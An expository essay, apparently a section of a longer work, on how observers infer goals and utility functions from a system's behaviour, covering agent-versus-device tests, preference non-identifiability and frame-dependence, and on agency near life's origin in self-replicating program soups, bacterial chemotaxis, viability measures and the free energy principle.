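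## Inferring a utility function from what a system does

An observer of an unfamiliar system has only its behaviour to go on, whereas the bookmaker knew the grain trader's preferences before making his first offer. For example, an observer might watch a yellow triangle move one cell at a time through a grid of walls and corridors. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay at fixed places in the grid. The observer sees all the triangle's moves but not what produces them, and has to judge whether it is trying to get somewhere.

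### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of nature and what we know about how the system is built. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with its beliefs and desires would do. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

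*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's distinction into a calculation. An observer computes which of two families of hypotheses makes the triangle's moves more probable.

The first family consists of devices, which react to the cell in front of them and to their own last move. There are six kinds of cell (wall, empty and the four colours) and four possible last moves, so a device can be in 24 situations. It has four possible moves in each, which makes about 280 trillion rules, and the rules may also be noisy. The first time a situation comes up, the observer gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move in that situation all n times so far, the observer gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) of doing so again. Device hypotheses therefore predict well when the triangle makes the same move each time a situation recurs.

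In the second family, each agent wants to reach one of the balloons. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, and so averages the probability of the triangle's moves over all values of ε. If there is only one best move toward a balloon at each step and the triangle makes it T times in a row, the average for that balloon is 1/(T + 1).

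Let D be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all devices, and G the same average over all agents. If the observer initially considers the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of G/(G + D) that the triangle is an agent. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of D and G, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
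|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Set off for one balloon, then went to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if goals can change, 92.14 if not | Depends on whether goals can change |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

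For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The triangle also counts as an agent on its clumsy run to the blue balloon, because a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to reach that balloon.

The other results show how much depends on the list of hypotheses. When the triangle changed direction, it looked like a device to an observer who assumed fixed goals, but like an agent to one who allowed a probability of 1/(t + 1) that the goal changes at step t. Random movement fits neither family well, but the observer has to put it in one of them. In another run, the triangle followed the walls, and the observer classified it as a device. Staying clear of walls wasn't among the four goals, so the observer could not have discovered it.

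The triangle had no goal of its own in any of these runs, because the experimenter chose its moves. The 940 to 1 result correctly showed that assuming a goal helps to predict the moves, but it couldn't show whether the goal was the triangle's or the experimenter's.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a much broader version, in which a device can be any computer program, weighted by length as in AIXI. Such a program can include a planner, which takes a goal and calculates the best moves. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by adding the planner's length to the description. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^1000 to 1, however long the observer watches. A weighting that also penalizes slow programs makes this limit much less strict, because planning takes time.

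### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideally shaped to stop the water, so an observer who considers only what the rock does might conclude that it wants the pipe blocked. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to *Agents and Devices* in *Discovering Agents*. They add that when a system has very few possible behaviours, each can already be described so briefly that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten the description. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would have the same shape if the pipe were wider.

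They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a hungry mouse chooses right.

A hungry mouse goes right when the cheese is usually on the right, but so does a mouse with a habit of going right. To tell them apart, the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The hungry mouse switches to the left, and the other doesn't. The experimenter can also put the cheese back on the right and make the ice under the mouse so slippery that 75% of the time it ends up on the side it didn't choose. The hungry mouse then does best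 by choosing left.

A further experiment tests whether the mouse values the right-hand square itself. The experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it stands, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, something an agent values for its own sake, or neither.

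By this test, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. The same reasoning applies to the yellow triangle, since the experimenter would press different keys if its controls were reversed.

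Kenton and colleagues' proof that their algorithm gives the right labels assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation. An experimenter can therefore use the algorithm to learn what a consistent mouse wants, but not to test whether the mouse is consistent. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter records. If the records include the mouse's position but not the cheese, the algorithm will label the right-hand square as something the mouse values for its own sake.

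### How much does a goal help?

Both tests so far sort systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour compared with random guessing. In its example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and each is equally likely. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

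To allow for incompetent mice, they consider a whole range of behaviour for each goal. In a situation s, the mouse makes the choice d with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s]), where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that choice. A mouse with β = 0 chooses at random, and a higher β means that it pursues the goal more reliably. The score for a single decision between n options is

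MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n),

where π_β is the behaviour predicted for a given β, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.)

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing uniformly, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible for one choice between two options.

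The score doesn't change if we double the utilities or add a constant to them, and it is zero for anything the mouse can't affect. Oesterheld also allows for what would happen anyway when he infers goals from patterns in a cellular automaton. Entropy usually rises whether or not a particular pattern is present, so its rise is no reason to think that increasing entropy is the pattern's goal.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance was an accident. They point out that one could easily give such a mouse a negative score.

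A bigger drawback is that the score compares the goal only with random movement, not with a simple habit. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes right out of habit scores 0.69 for wanting cheese. When the observer has no goal in mind, the method looks for the best-fitting goal in a chosen class of utility functions. If that class includes functions that reward the mouse for its own movements, every perfectly predictable mouse gets the highest score.

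### One mouse, four sets of wishes

The mouse that runs away from cheese illustrates a deeper problem, because an observer sees only what an agent does and has to infer both its goals and how it acts on them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, and the planner p turns R into behaviour, including any mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

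Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three cells, with a nest on the left and cheese on the right. From the left or middle cell it always steps right, and in the right-hand cell it stays put. The observer knows this for certain and has nothing more to learn from watching. At least four descriptions fit:

| Value of being in the left, middle and right cells | How the mouse chooses | What a helper should do |
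|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | It always takes the best course | Carry it to the cheese |
| 0, 0, −1 | It always takes the worst course | Keep it away from the cheese |
| 0, 0, 0 | It has a fixed habit and no goal | Nothing |
| 1, 0, 0 | It wants to be in its nest but can't resist the smell | Carry it to the nest |

Any reward function fits the mouse's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. A helper's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done, as measured by the mouse's true reward function. Whatever the helper does, even if it compromises between reward functions, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function consistent with the mouse's behaviour.

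Normally we would choose the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits has to produce the mouse's moves, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves alone. The description with a fixed habit only adds a reward of zero to that shortest program for the moves, so it is always close to the shortest description possible.

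The same is true of a maximizer that gets a reward of 1 for each of its habitual moves, like the rock whose utility function rewarded whatever it did, and of a minimizer of the negative of that reward. Turning any maximizer of R into a minimizer of −R takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the mouse loves cheese or hates it. These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

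A program for a habit can contain a planner that calculates the route to the cheese, and the observer can still call the whole program a habit. The habit explanation can therefore stay short even in a large maze, where a list of moves would be much longer than "go to the cheese". This is why the evidence for an agent had an upper limit in the broad version of *Agents and Devices*.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would accept is usually longer than these, because it would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, but don't prove it.

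How much this matters depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring something just means choosing it, a maximizer of R and a minimizer of −R have the same utility function, and the difference between them is only verbal. The mouse that can't resist the smell is a more serious case, because this definition implies that it prefers cheese to its nest and so isn't making a mistake. The definition seems too strong for people, who often fail at things without wanting to.

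Yet people often judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The other methods have such assumptions built in. Orseau and colleagues suppose that an agent makes one kind of best move at a constant rate and errs at random, and Kenton and colleagues suppose that it doesn't err.

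Looking inside the system may help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would be making an inscription error if we assumed, without checking, that a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

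### The interpreter's part

Some formal accounts make the interpreter part of the definition. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo ask whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having beliefs and goals, rather than whether attributing them improves our predictions. The interpreter chooses a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), which is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters, and translates each internal state of the system into a belief about what is hidden. The interpretation is consistent if these beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires and the system always acts optimally given its current belief.

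Suppose a mouse's nose points to the side with the cheese 80% of the time, and the mouse remembers only its last sniff. After one sniff from the left, it should be 80% sure that the cheese is on the left. After two, it should be 94% sure, but its memory is the same as after one. So we can't interpret it as an ideal reasoner about cheese that stays in one place. If somebody puts out fresh cheese at random before every sniff, earlier sniffs don't matter and 80% is always correct, so the same mouse is an ideal reasoner. Nothing about the mouse determines which of these problems it is solving.

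Simon McGregor, timorl and Virgo developed this approach in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), which is about attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets a system's outward behaviour without using its internal state.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that a system has agency only relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four commitments, one for each property an agent needs. One property is individuality, a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. Another is being the source of its own actions, and whether a system has this property can depend on which causal variables we use. The paper leaves a precise mathematical account of reference frames to future work.

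For example, the yellow triangle's actions come from outside the system if we draw the boundary around the triangle alone, but from inside if we include the experimenter. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that choosing variables amounts to choosing a frame, and that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on that frame.

In an online exchange about reverse-engineering goals, one participant proposed a definition that doesn't depend on any one goal: an intelligent agent is a system that can represent all sorts of goals and steer towards them. Another asked whether a machine that only wants paperclips can steer towards a world with few of them. The reply was that it can if it could learn to do so when rewarded for it. The questioner thought this might require dividing the machine into a part that holds the goal and a part that pursues it. If so, the interpreter would also have to decide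 where to draw that boundary.

The questioner also suggested using value functions, which give a value to every state, including those that are useful only as a step towards something else. Value functions are often easier to infer. In the run where the triangle changed direction, it was for a while clearly heading away from the magenta balloon and down a corridor, but the observer couldn't yet tell which of the other balloons it was after.

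### Is agency a natural kind?

If agency depends on a frame, it may not be a real category at all. The philosopher S. J. Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests. Beard models the argument on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit held that whether someone is still the same person is really a question about other facts, which "the same person" summarizes usefully except in unusual cases, where the summary fails. Beard thinks "agent" similarly summarizes facts about how a system makes decisions. The summary works well when people apply it to each other but may be misleading for AI systems.

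One critic replied that W. V. Quine considered a concept legitimate if it is useful in science, and that by this standard agency is as natural as many concepts in biology. The critic also thought Beard was wrong to focus on the VNM axioms, which are about rationality, because many accounts of agency don't mention them. Beard largely accepted this, and doubted that "natural kind" is itself a natural kind. But Beard thought that people who discuss AI often assume without saying so that agents will become rational.

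Another critic argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that can move, sense and manipulate things, but agreed with Beard about utility functions. The critic said that a function that captured an organism's actual behaviour would be at least about as complex as its genome, and that the behaviour would still sometimes be inconsistent or leave options unranked.

A third pointed out that thinking in terms of goals helps people foresee how AI systems might go wrong. Beard answered with a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This was good safety advice, and it had no effect on the uranium, but describing AI as goal-directed might affect an AI system if those descriptions end up in its training data.

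The critics are right that a concept can be useful without a sharp boundary. Frame-dependence also doesn't make agency a matter of opinion, because anyone who starts with the same two families of hypotheses will get odds of 940 to 1 for the run to the magenta balloon. Beard's doubt is stronger against the inference from being an agent to having a utility function, because a goal can be the best available explanation of a clumsy route to a balloon even when no utility function predicts every step.

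### What an observer can find out

These methods are best suited to the question of economy. Orseau and colleagues compare a goal directly with a reaction rule, which is informative as long as the goals and rules considered are realistic. The comparison becomes much less useful if the rules include every possible program, because a rule can then contain a planner.

The object of a system's behaviour is harder to identify. An intervention like the candle under the thermostat's strip can only test candidates the observer thought of. In all the grid examples, the candidates are balloons, cells and pieces of cheese, described in everyday terms. A positive result is therefore evidence for a utility function over such things, not over complete physical states or histories.

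Observers mostly assume that the triangle acts consistently. They can measure how often it departs from the best route, but they have to decide whether a departure is a mistake, a change of goal or a sign that it had no goal. Watching it for longer may not settle this, because all three can fit the same moves.

An observer can learn very little about a system's mechanism from its behaviour alone. Orseau and colleagues mention a neural network within the go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than its numerical weights, yet the network only reacts to the position on the board. Biehl and Virgo's test uses a system's internal states, but the observer needs to know those states before applying it.

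## Self-replicating programs, droplets and bacteria: agency near the origin of life

An experimenter chose the yellow triangle's moves, but nobody designed or steered the first living things. Nobody observed the origin of life, so the evidence comes from computer simulations, laboratory droplets and simple living cells such as bacteria. Bacteria are an imperfect guide because they have evolved for billions of years, and droplets are imperfect because they haven't evolved at all. Some oil droplets swim through water towards the source of a chemical, but they move because the chemical makes the surface tension around them uneven. As with the falling stone, we can predict a droplet's path from the forces on it, and assuming it has a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

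### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues created a "soup" of random computer programs to see whether any would begin to copy themselves. The soup usually held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Their language has ten instructions, which move two heads along the code, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one head to the other, or repeat a loop. All other bytes do nothing when the computer reaches them. Each program reads and writes on the tape that holds its code, so it can rewrite itself and anything joined to it.

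In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into a 128-byte tape, runs the tape and splits it back into two programs. It also changes a few bytes at random. It never scores, adds or removes programs, so the experiment has no fitness function.

In one run traced byte by byte, the first self-replicator appeared at epoch 2,355. When it came first in a pair, it overwrote the second program with its own code. This replicator couldn't tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs.

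Replicators were rarely there from the start. When the team stopped 1,000 fresh runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only three. When it added one handwritten replicator to each soup, replicators took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. With the random changes turned off, replicators still took over in about half of the long runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

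Two years later, an overlapping team revised this conclusion. The first experiment could detect replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program directly, by running it with random partners for five generations and checking whether most of its bytes survived. They then compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
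|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as common as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can start the two heads at matching positions in the two programs. Interaction produces replicators faster than the crudest random search, but more slowly than a random search with a sensible mix of bytes. But a replicator can't spread without interaction, because it needs other programs to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that assembled longer pieces of code from pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

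The length of the shortest possible replicator may also affect whether any arise. In a version of the language Forth that allows a one-byte replicator, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicators arose in billions of executions.

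An observer could correctly predict that a replicator will overwrite its neighbour by giving it a utility function that counts its copies in the soup. But the observer could predict the same thing from the replicator's code, a loop of fewer than twenty instructions that copies a byte, moves both heads and repeats. The utility function would also lead the observer to expect the replicator to protect itself, which it has no way of doing. About half the time, it is the second program in its pair, where the first may destroy it.

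If the experimenters changed the copy instruction so that it erased bytes, the replicator would run the same loop and erase its neighbour, so the replicator isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. The soup might eventually produce replicators suited to the new instruction, just as soups in different languages produce different replicators. But this would take many epochs, and the soup's search is no better than well-chosen random trials.

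A utility function doesn't help predict the speed of a takeover either. If any two of n programs can meet, replicators typically fill half the soup in about log n epochs. If the programs sit on a square grid and meet only their neighbours, the time grows as √n. Both results follow from how copying works and which programs can meet.

### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a much better candidate for an agent. It swims by rotating its flagella, which are long, thin filaments. When they rotate counterclockwise, the cell swims fairly straight for about a second, and when they rotate clockwise, it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction. The cell can't steer, but its chemistry can make tumbling more or less likely.

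Most bacteria are too small to compare concentrations at their two ends, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.) They compare the present with the recent past instead. If the concentration of an attractant has risen over the last few seconds, the cell tumbles less and keeps going. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry behind this:

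1. Molecules of the attractant bind to receptors on the cell's surface, which reduces the activity of an enzyme called CheA.
2. CheA attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. With less active CheA, the cell has less CheY carrying phosphate.
3. CheY with phosphate makes the flagella reverse, so the cell tumbles less and its runs get longer.
4. The enzyme CheR then adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active again. Another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags when receptors are too active.

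The tags change more slowly than the receptors respond, so they act as a short-term memory of earlier concentrations. A cell that swims into water with twice as much attractant tumbles less for a while, then returns to its usual rate even though the concentration is still twice as high. A second cell that reaches the same concentration from a higher one tumbles more.

This feedback keeps the amount of phosphorylated CheY near an intermediate level. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* points out that the flagellar motor responds only within a narrow range of this signal. The cell therefore regulates an internal signal, and it moves up a gradient because rising concentrations keep disturbing that signal.

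An experimenter can test whether the cell is after food or only the signal by offering it a chemical that triggers its receptors but has no food value. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively. He also found mutants that could still metabolize a chemical but were no longer attracted to it. *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* reports a more recent experiment, in which the source contained a repellent mixed with either methylaspartate, which the cells can't use as food, or the usable amino acids aspartate and serine. For about three hours the bacteria gathered in similar patterns whichever attractant the source contained.

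The cell's attractions are related to what it eats, though. According to the review *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, the strongest attractants of a given chemical type tend to be the ones bacteria prefer to consume. Bacteria that acquired the ability to digest pollutants apparently also evolved an attraction to them. The match is looser in some species. In *Structural basis for ligand recognition by a Cache chemosensory domain*, a plant pathogen's attraction to four small organic acids only partly matched its use of them as food.

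Natural selection explains why the signal usually leads to food, since cells with more useful receptors left more descendants. Whether selection maximizes fitness is a separate question. A cell in a dish of methylaspartate has inherited these receptors, but its chemotaxis system does not check whether they are leading it to food.

### When metabolism controls movement

Some bacteria respond to whether a chemical feeds them. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* isn't attracted to a chemical that resembles a food but that it can't use. Blocking its metabolism of one food ends its attraction to that food alone, and supplying another usable food prevents attraction to every chemical studied. *E. coli* may have a similar mechanism alongside its receptors. Adler reported that it wasn't attracted to glycerol, which it metabolizes well, but later experimenters saw it swim towards glycerol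 at similar concentrations.

In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) asked how little machinery this requires. Their simulated cell absorbs a material and a source of energy. A catalyst inside the cell turns these into waste and more of the catalyst. The catalyst breaks down over time, so the metabolism stops if the cell goes too long without resources.

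The cell has no sensors. Its probability of tumbling is proportional to its concentration of catalyst, so it runs when it has little catalyst and tumbles on the spot when it has a lot. It wanders until it happens to find good conditions and then stays there. *E. coli* behaves in a similar way when experimenters disable its normal signalling pathway.

Methylaspartate would hold this simulated cell in place only if it contributed to the cell's metabolism. But the cell still responds to something inside itself. A chemical that slowed the breakdown of the catalyst would also keep the cell in place, even with no food nearby. Basing movement on metabolism matches the cell's behaviour more closely to its needs, but doesn't give it a goal about the outside world.

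Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, simulated cells that responded only to their surroundings and cells that responded only to their metabolism. Both kinds sometimes failed to do what would have kept them alive longer. A simple switch between the two responses combined them effectively.

### Continued existence instead of utility

The simulated cell's metabolism suggests a different kind of goal, one that nobody had to assign. The cell must keep finding resources to continue existing. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) are among the theorists who include self-maintenance in the definition of agency. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, summarizes their shared view that agency is an autonomous system's capacity to interact with its environment in a way that maintains its own internal organization. A system is autonomous in this sense if its parts produce and maintain one another,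 as the enzymes in a cell do. The thermostat isn't autonomous, because nothing in it can make a new metal strip.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned a similar idea into a calculation. They ask how much of a system's information about its environment it needs in order to go on existing. They measure its degree of existence by a viability function,

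V(p) = −S(p) = Σₓ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x, and S is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The reason for using entropy is that a living cell occupies a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms. If its probability is spread widely, it is almost certainly no longer alive.

The value of information is the viability the system loses if we scramble the correlation between it and its environment:

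ΔV = V(p) − V(p̂) = S(p̂) − S(p).

Here p gives the probabilities of the system's states at some later time, and p̂ gives them if the system starts with its information scrambled. Suppose food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and the cell starts with a record of which side it's on. If the cell eats, it stays in one organized state; otherwise it falls apart and is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 other states. With its information intact, the cell always eats, so its final entropy is zero. With the information scrambled, it eats half the time, and its final entropy is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 bits. The information therefore adds 6 bits of viability.

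The cell may also carry 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. Here, that scrambling destroys the 1,000 useless bits and keeps the one bit about the food. They call the remaining information semantic information, and suggest that the more of it a system has, the more the system is an autonomous agent.

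By this measure, a rock isn't an agent, because swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble faster. A hurricane isn't one either, because it will last about as long over any similar stretch of warm ocean. A bird that has hidden its food for the winter scores well, because moving the bird to a strange forest may kill it. A bacterium that senses gradients also has semantic information, which it acquires as it swims.

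V is not a utility function in the VNM sense. Suppose a cell could be in state A for certain or state B for certain. Both prospects have zero entropy, so they have the same viability. An even chance of A or B has an entropy of 1 bit, so its viability is lower. But under the independence axiom, an agent that is indifferent between A and B must also be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between them. Ranking prospects by negative entropy therefore violates the axiom, and no assignment of utilities to A and B reproduces the ranking.

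Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention another viability function that avoids this problem, the probability that the system is in one of its viable states. This is the expected value of a function that is 1 for viable states and 0 for the rest, so it has the form of a utility function over physical states. But using it for a bacterium requires listing the states in which the bacterium counts as viable, which they consider incredibly hard. The entropy version needs no such list, but it could rate a human who turned into a rhinoceros as equally viable, because the entropy could stay just as low.

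In either version, a scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this, but argue that viability is less arbitrary than utility because it is defined for any physical system and nearly every goal requires survival. They also hope that physics might eventually determine the right function. For now, if the scientist put survival into the measure, it would be an inscription error to conclude that the cell "values" its own survival. The calculation does show which of the cell's correlations with the environment help it survive.

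### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an attempt to derive goals and beliefs from existence itself. In Friston, Da Costa and Parr's version (*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, 2020), anything that stays distinct from its surroundings and settles into a steady state can be interpreted as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference.

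The argument divides the variables that describe the world into external ones (ψ), internal ones (λ), and a boundary of sensory variables (s) and active variables (a). The boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that once s and a are known, the internal variables give no further information about the external ones. For a bacterium, the sensory variables might be the states of the cell membrane.

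The next assumption is that each state has a stable long-run probability p*. The surprisal of a state is −ln p*, so a state the system occupies 90% of the time has a surprisal of 0.11, and one it occupies 10% of the time has a surprisal of 2.30. The system moves towards states with lower surprisal, apart from random disturbances and a circulating motion that leaves surprisal unchanged.

The last step treats the internal variables as encoding a belief q(ψ | λ) about what is outside. The free energy is

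F = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D(q(ψ | λ) ‖ p*(ψ | s, a, λ)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from de Blanc's procedure, measures how far the belief is from the correct probabilities. If the internal and active variables change so as to reduce F, the system seems to hold accurate beliefs and to act so as to remain in its usual states. The long-run probabilities then encode its goals, and ln p* plays much the same part as a utility function over physical states.

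In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found gaps in this derivation. Some versions define the Markov blanket by the direct influences between variables, and others by statistical independence. They gave counterexamples showing that neither definition implies the other. They also constructed a system that satisfies both definitions but contradicts the principle's central lemma, that F can describe the motion of the internal and active variables.

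Biehl and colleagues also objected to the Bayesian interpretation. The original argument was that the belief is correct because the divergence D has stopped changing, but a quantity can stop changing at any value. The lemma would be true if q depended on s and a and equaled the correct probabilities, but it would then be trivial. They didn't conclude that the general idea was worthless, and they exempted models that assume from the start that an agent minimizes free energy.

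Friston and colleagues replied to the first version of the critique that some of its observations were correct but "none confound" the principle. They conceded that early accounts had failed to say that the principle applies only when the Markov blanket results from a sparse pattern of influences. They argued that the counterexamples don't have the required form. They also considered it unremarkable that the divergence might be large, because the inference could be approximate. The dispute continued over a later critique by Aguilera and colleagues. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, rejected parts of that critique but credited it with improving their field's understanding of the principle.

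The reply saves the principle by narrowing it, so a theorist now has to show that a given bacterium meets the conditions. Even then, the principle would give little support to the physical-outcome model. It defines a system's "goals" as the states the system is usually in, so we have to know what the system does before we can say what it wants, as with the rock that counted as perfectly maximizing its own behaviour. Taken literally, the principle implies that a bacterium that is short of food for nine-tenths of its life prefers this to having enough.

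Friston and colleagues themselves call the derivation "just a theoretical exercise" until someone uses it to build a system. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* uses it to build a simulated bacterium that learns to climb gradients by minimizing expected free energy. Its designers don't offer it as a realistic account of how bacteria do so.

### Purpose in behaviour and purpose in chemistry

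Fulda argues that a scientific account of biological agency must say what agency physically consists of, without using words like "goal", and must also show that goals explain something that physical causes don't. He thinks the self-maintenance accounts do the first but not the second, because if the network of parts explains everything the cell does, the cell's goals add nothing to the explanation.

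A rival approach, which Fulda calls ecological and associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, starts from behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle did. An amoeba hunting smaller cells adjusts in a similar way, although it has no legs or brain. Both keep to a goal despite disturbances, changing their route as needed. The ecological approach explains this common pattern but not the physical organization that produces it.

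Fulda proposes combining the two approaches in stages. Biologists would first identify agents by their behaviour, much as physicists group very different materials that behave alike near a phase transition. They would then explain how a self-maintaining organization produces that behaviour. This seems sensible, because the first stage can establish that there is something for the second to explain.

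Fulda's test for a goal is whether the system would have acted differently if the goal had required it. A bacterium passes this test for the goal of reaching higher concentrations of aspartate, since it gets there from many starting points and recovers from being knocked off course. It does worse if the goal is food, because it also gathers around methylaspartate, which it can't metabolize. The test doesn't require the agent to assign a number to every outcome. An amoeba can have the goal of catching its prey without ranking every other possible outcome.

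### Persistence, selection and reason

Three kinds of constraint affect which agents can exist, and they apply to these systems to different degrees. The first is that an agent must persist, with enough of a boundary that we can identify it again later. But it can't be completely sealed off, because it needs resources and information from outside. The free energy principle is an attempt to describe this constraint mathematically.

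Natural selection can begin only once there are persisting things that copy themselves with some variation, so the first replicator has to arise in some other way, as it did in the soup. Reason adds further constraints, such as the laws of probability and the VNM axioms, but these apply only to agents that can compare alternatives and revise their choices. When agents arise from matter without a designer, the constraints have to come in roughly this order. A designer can impose all three at once, as the theorists did with the diamond maximizer.

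The first two constraints apply to *E. coli*, but the third barely does, because a bacterium can't notice that its preferences are cyclic or make a contract to fix them. If its behaviour is consistent, this must be because selection favoured consistent chemistry, or because the chemistry is too simple to produce inconsistent behaviour.

### What a bacterium compares

The ranking "more aspartate is better" fits much of a bacterium's behaviour, though its responses to mixtures can look less consistent than they are. When the source contained both acid and aspartate, the population eventually split into two groups. The bacteria had probably been eating the aspartate, which changed the gradient around them, so the split is weak evidence that the cells ranked the mixture differently. The ranking of *Azospirillum* does depend on its circumstances, because a well-fed cell is no longer attracted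 to other food. A utility function can allow for this only if its inputs include the state of the cell's metabolism.

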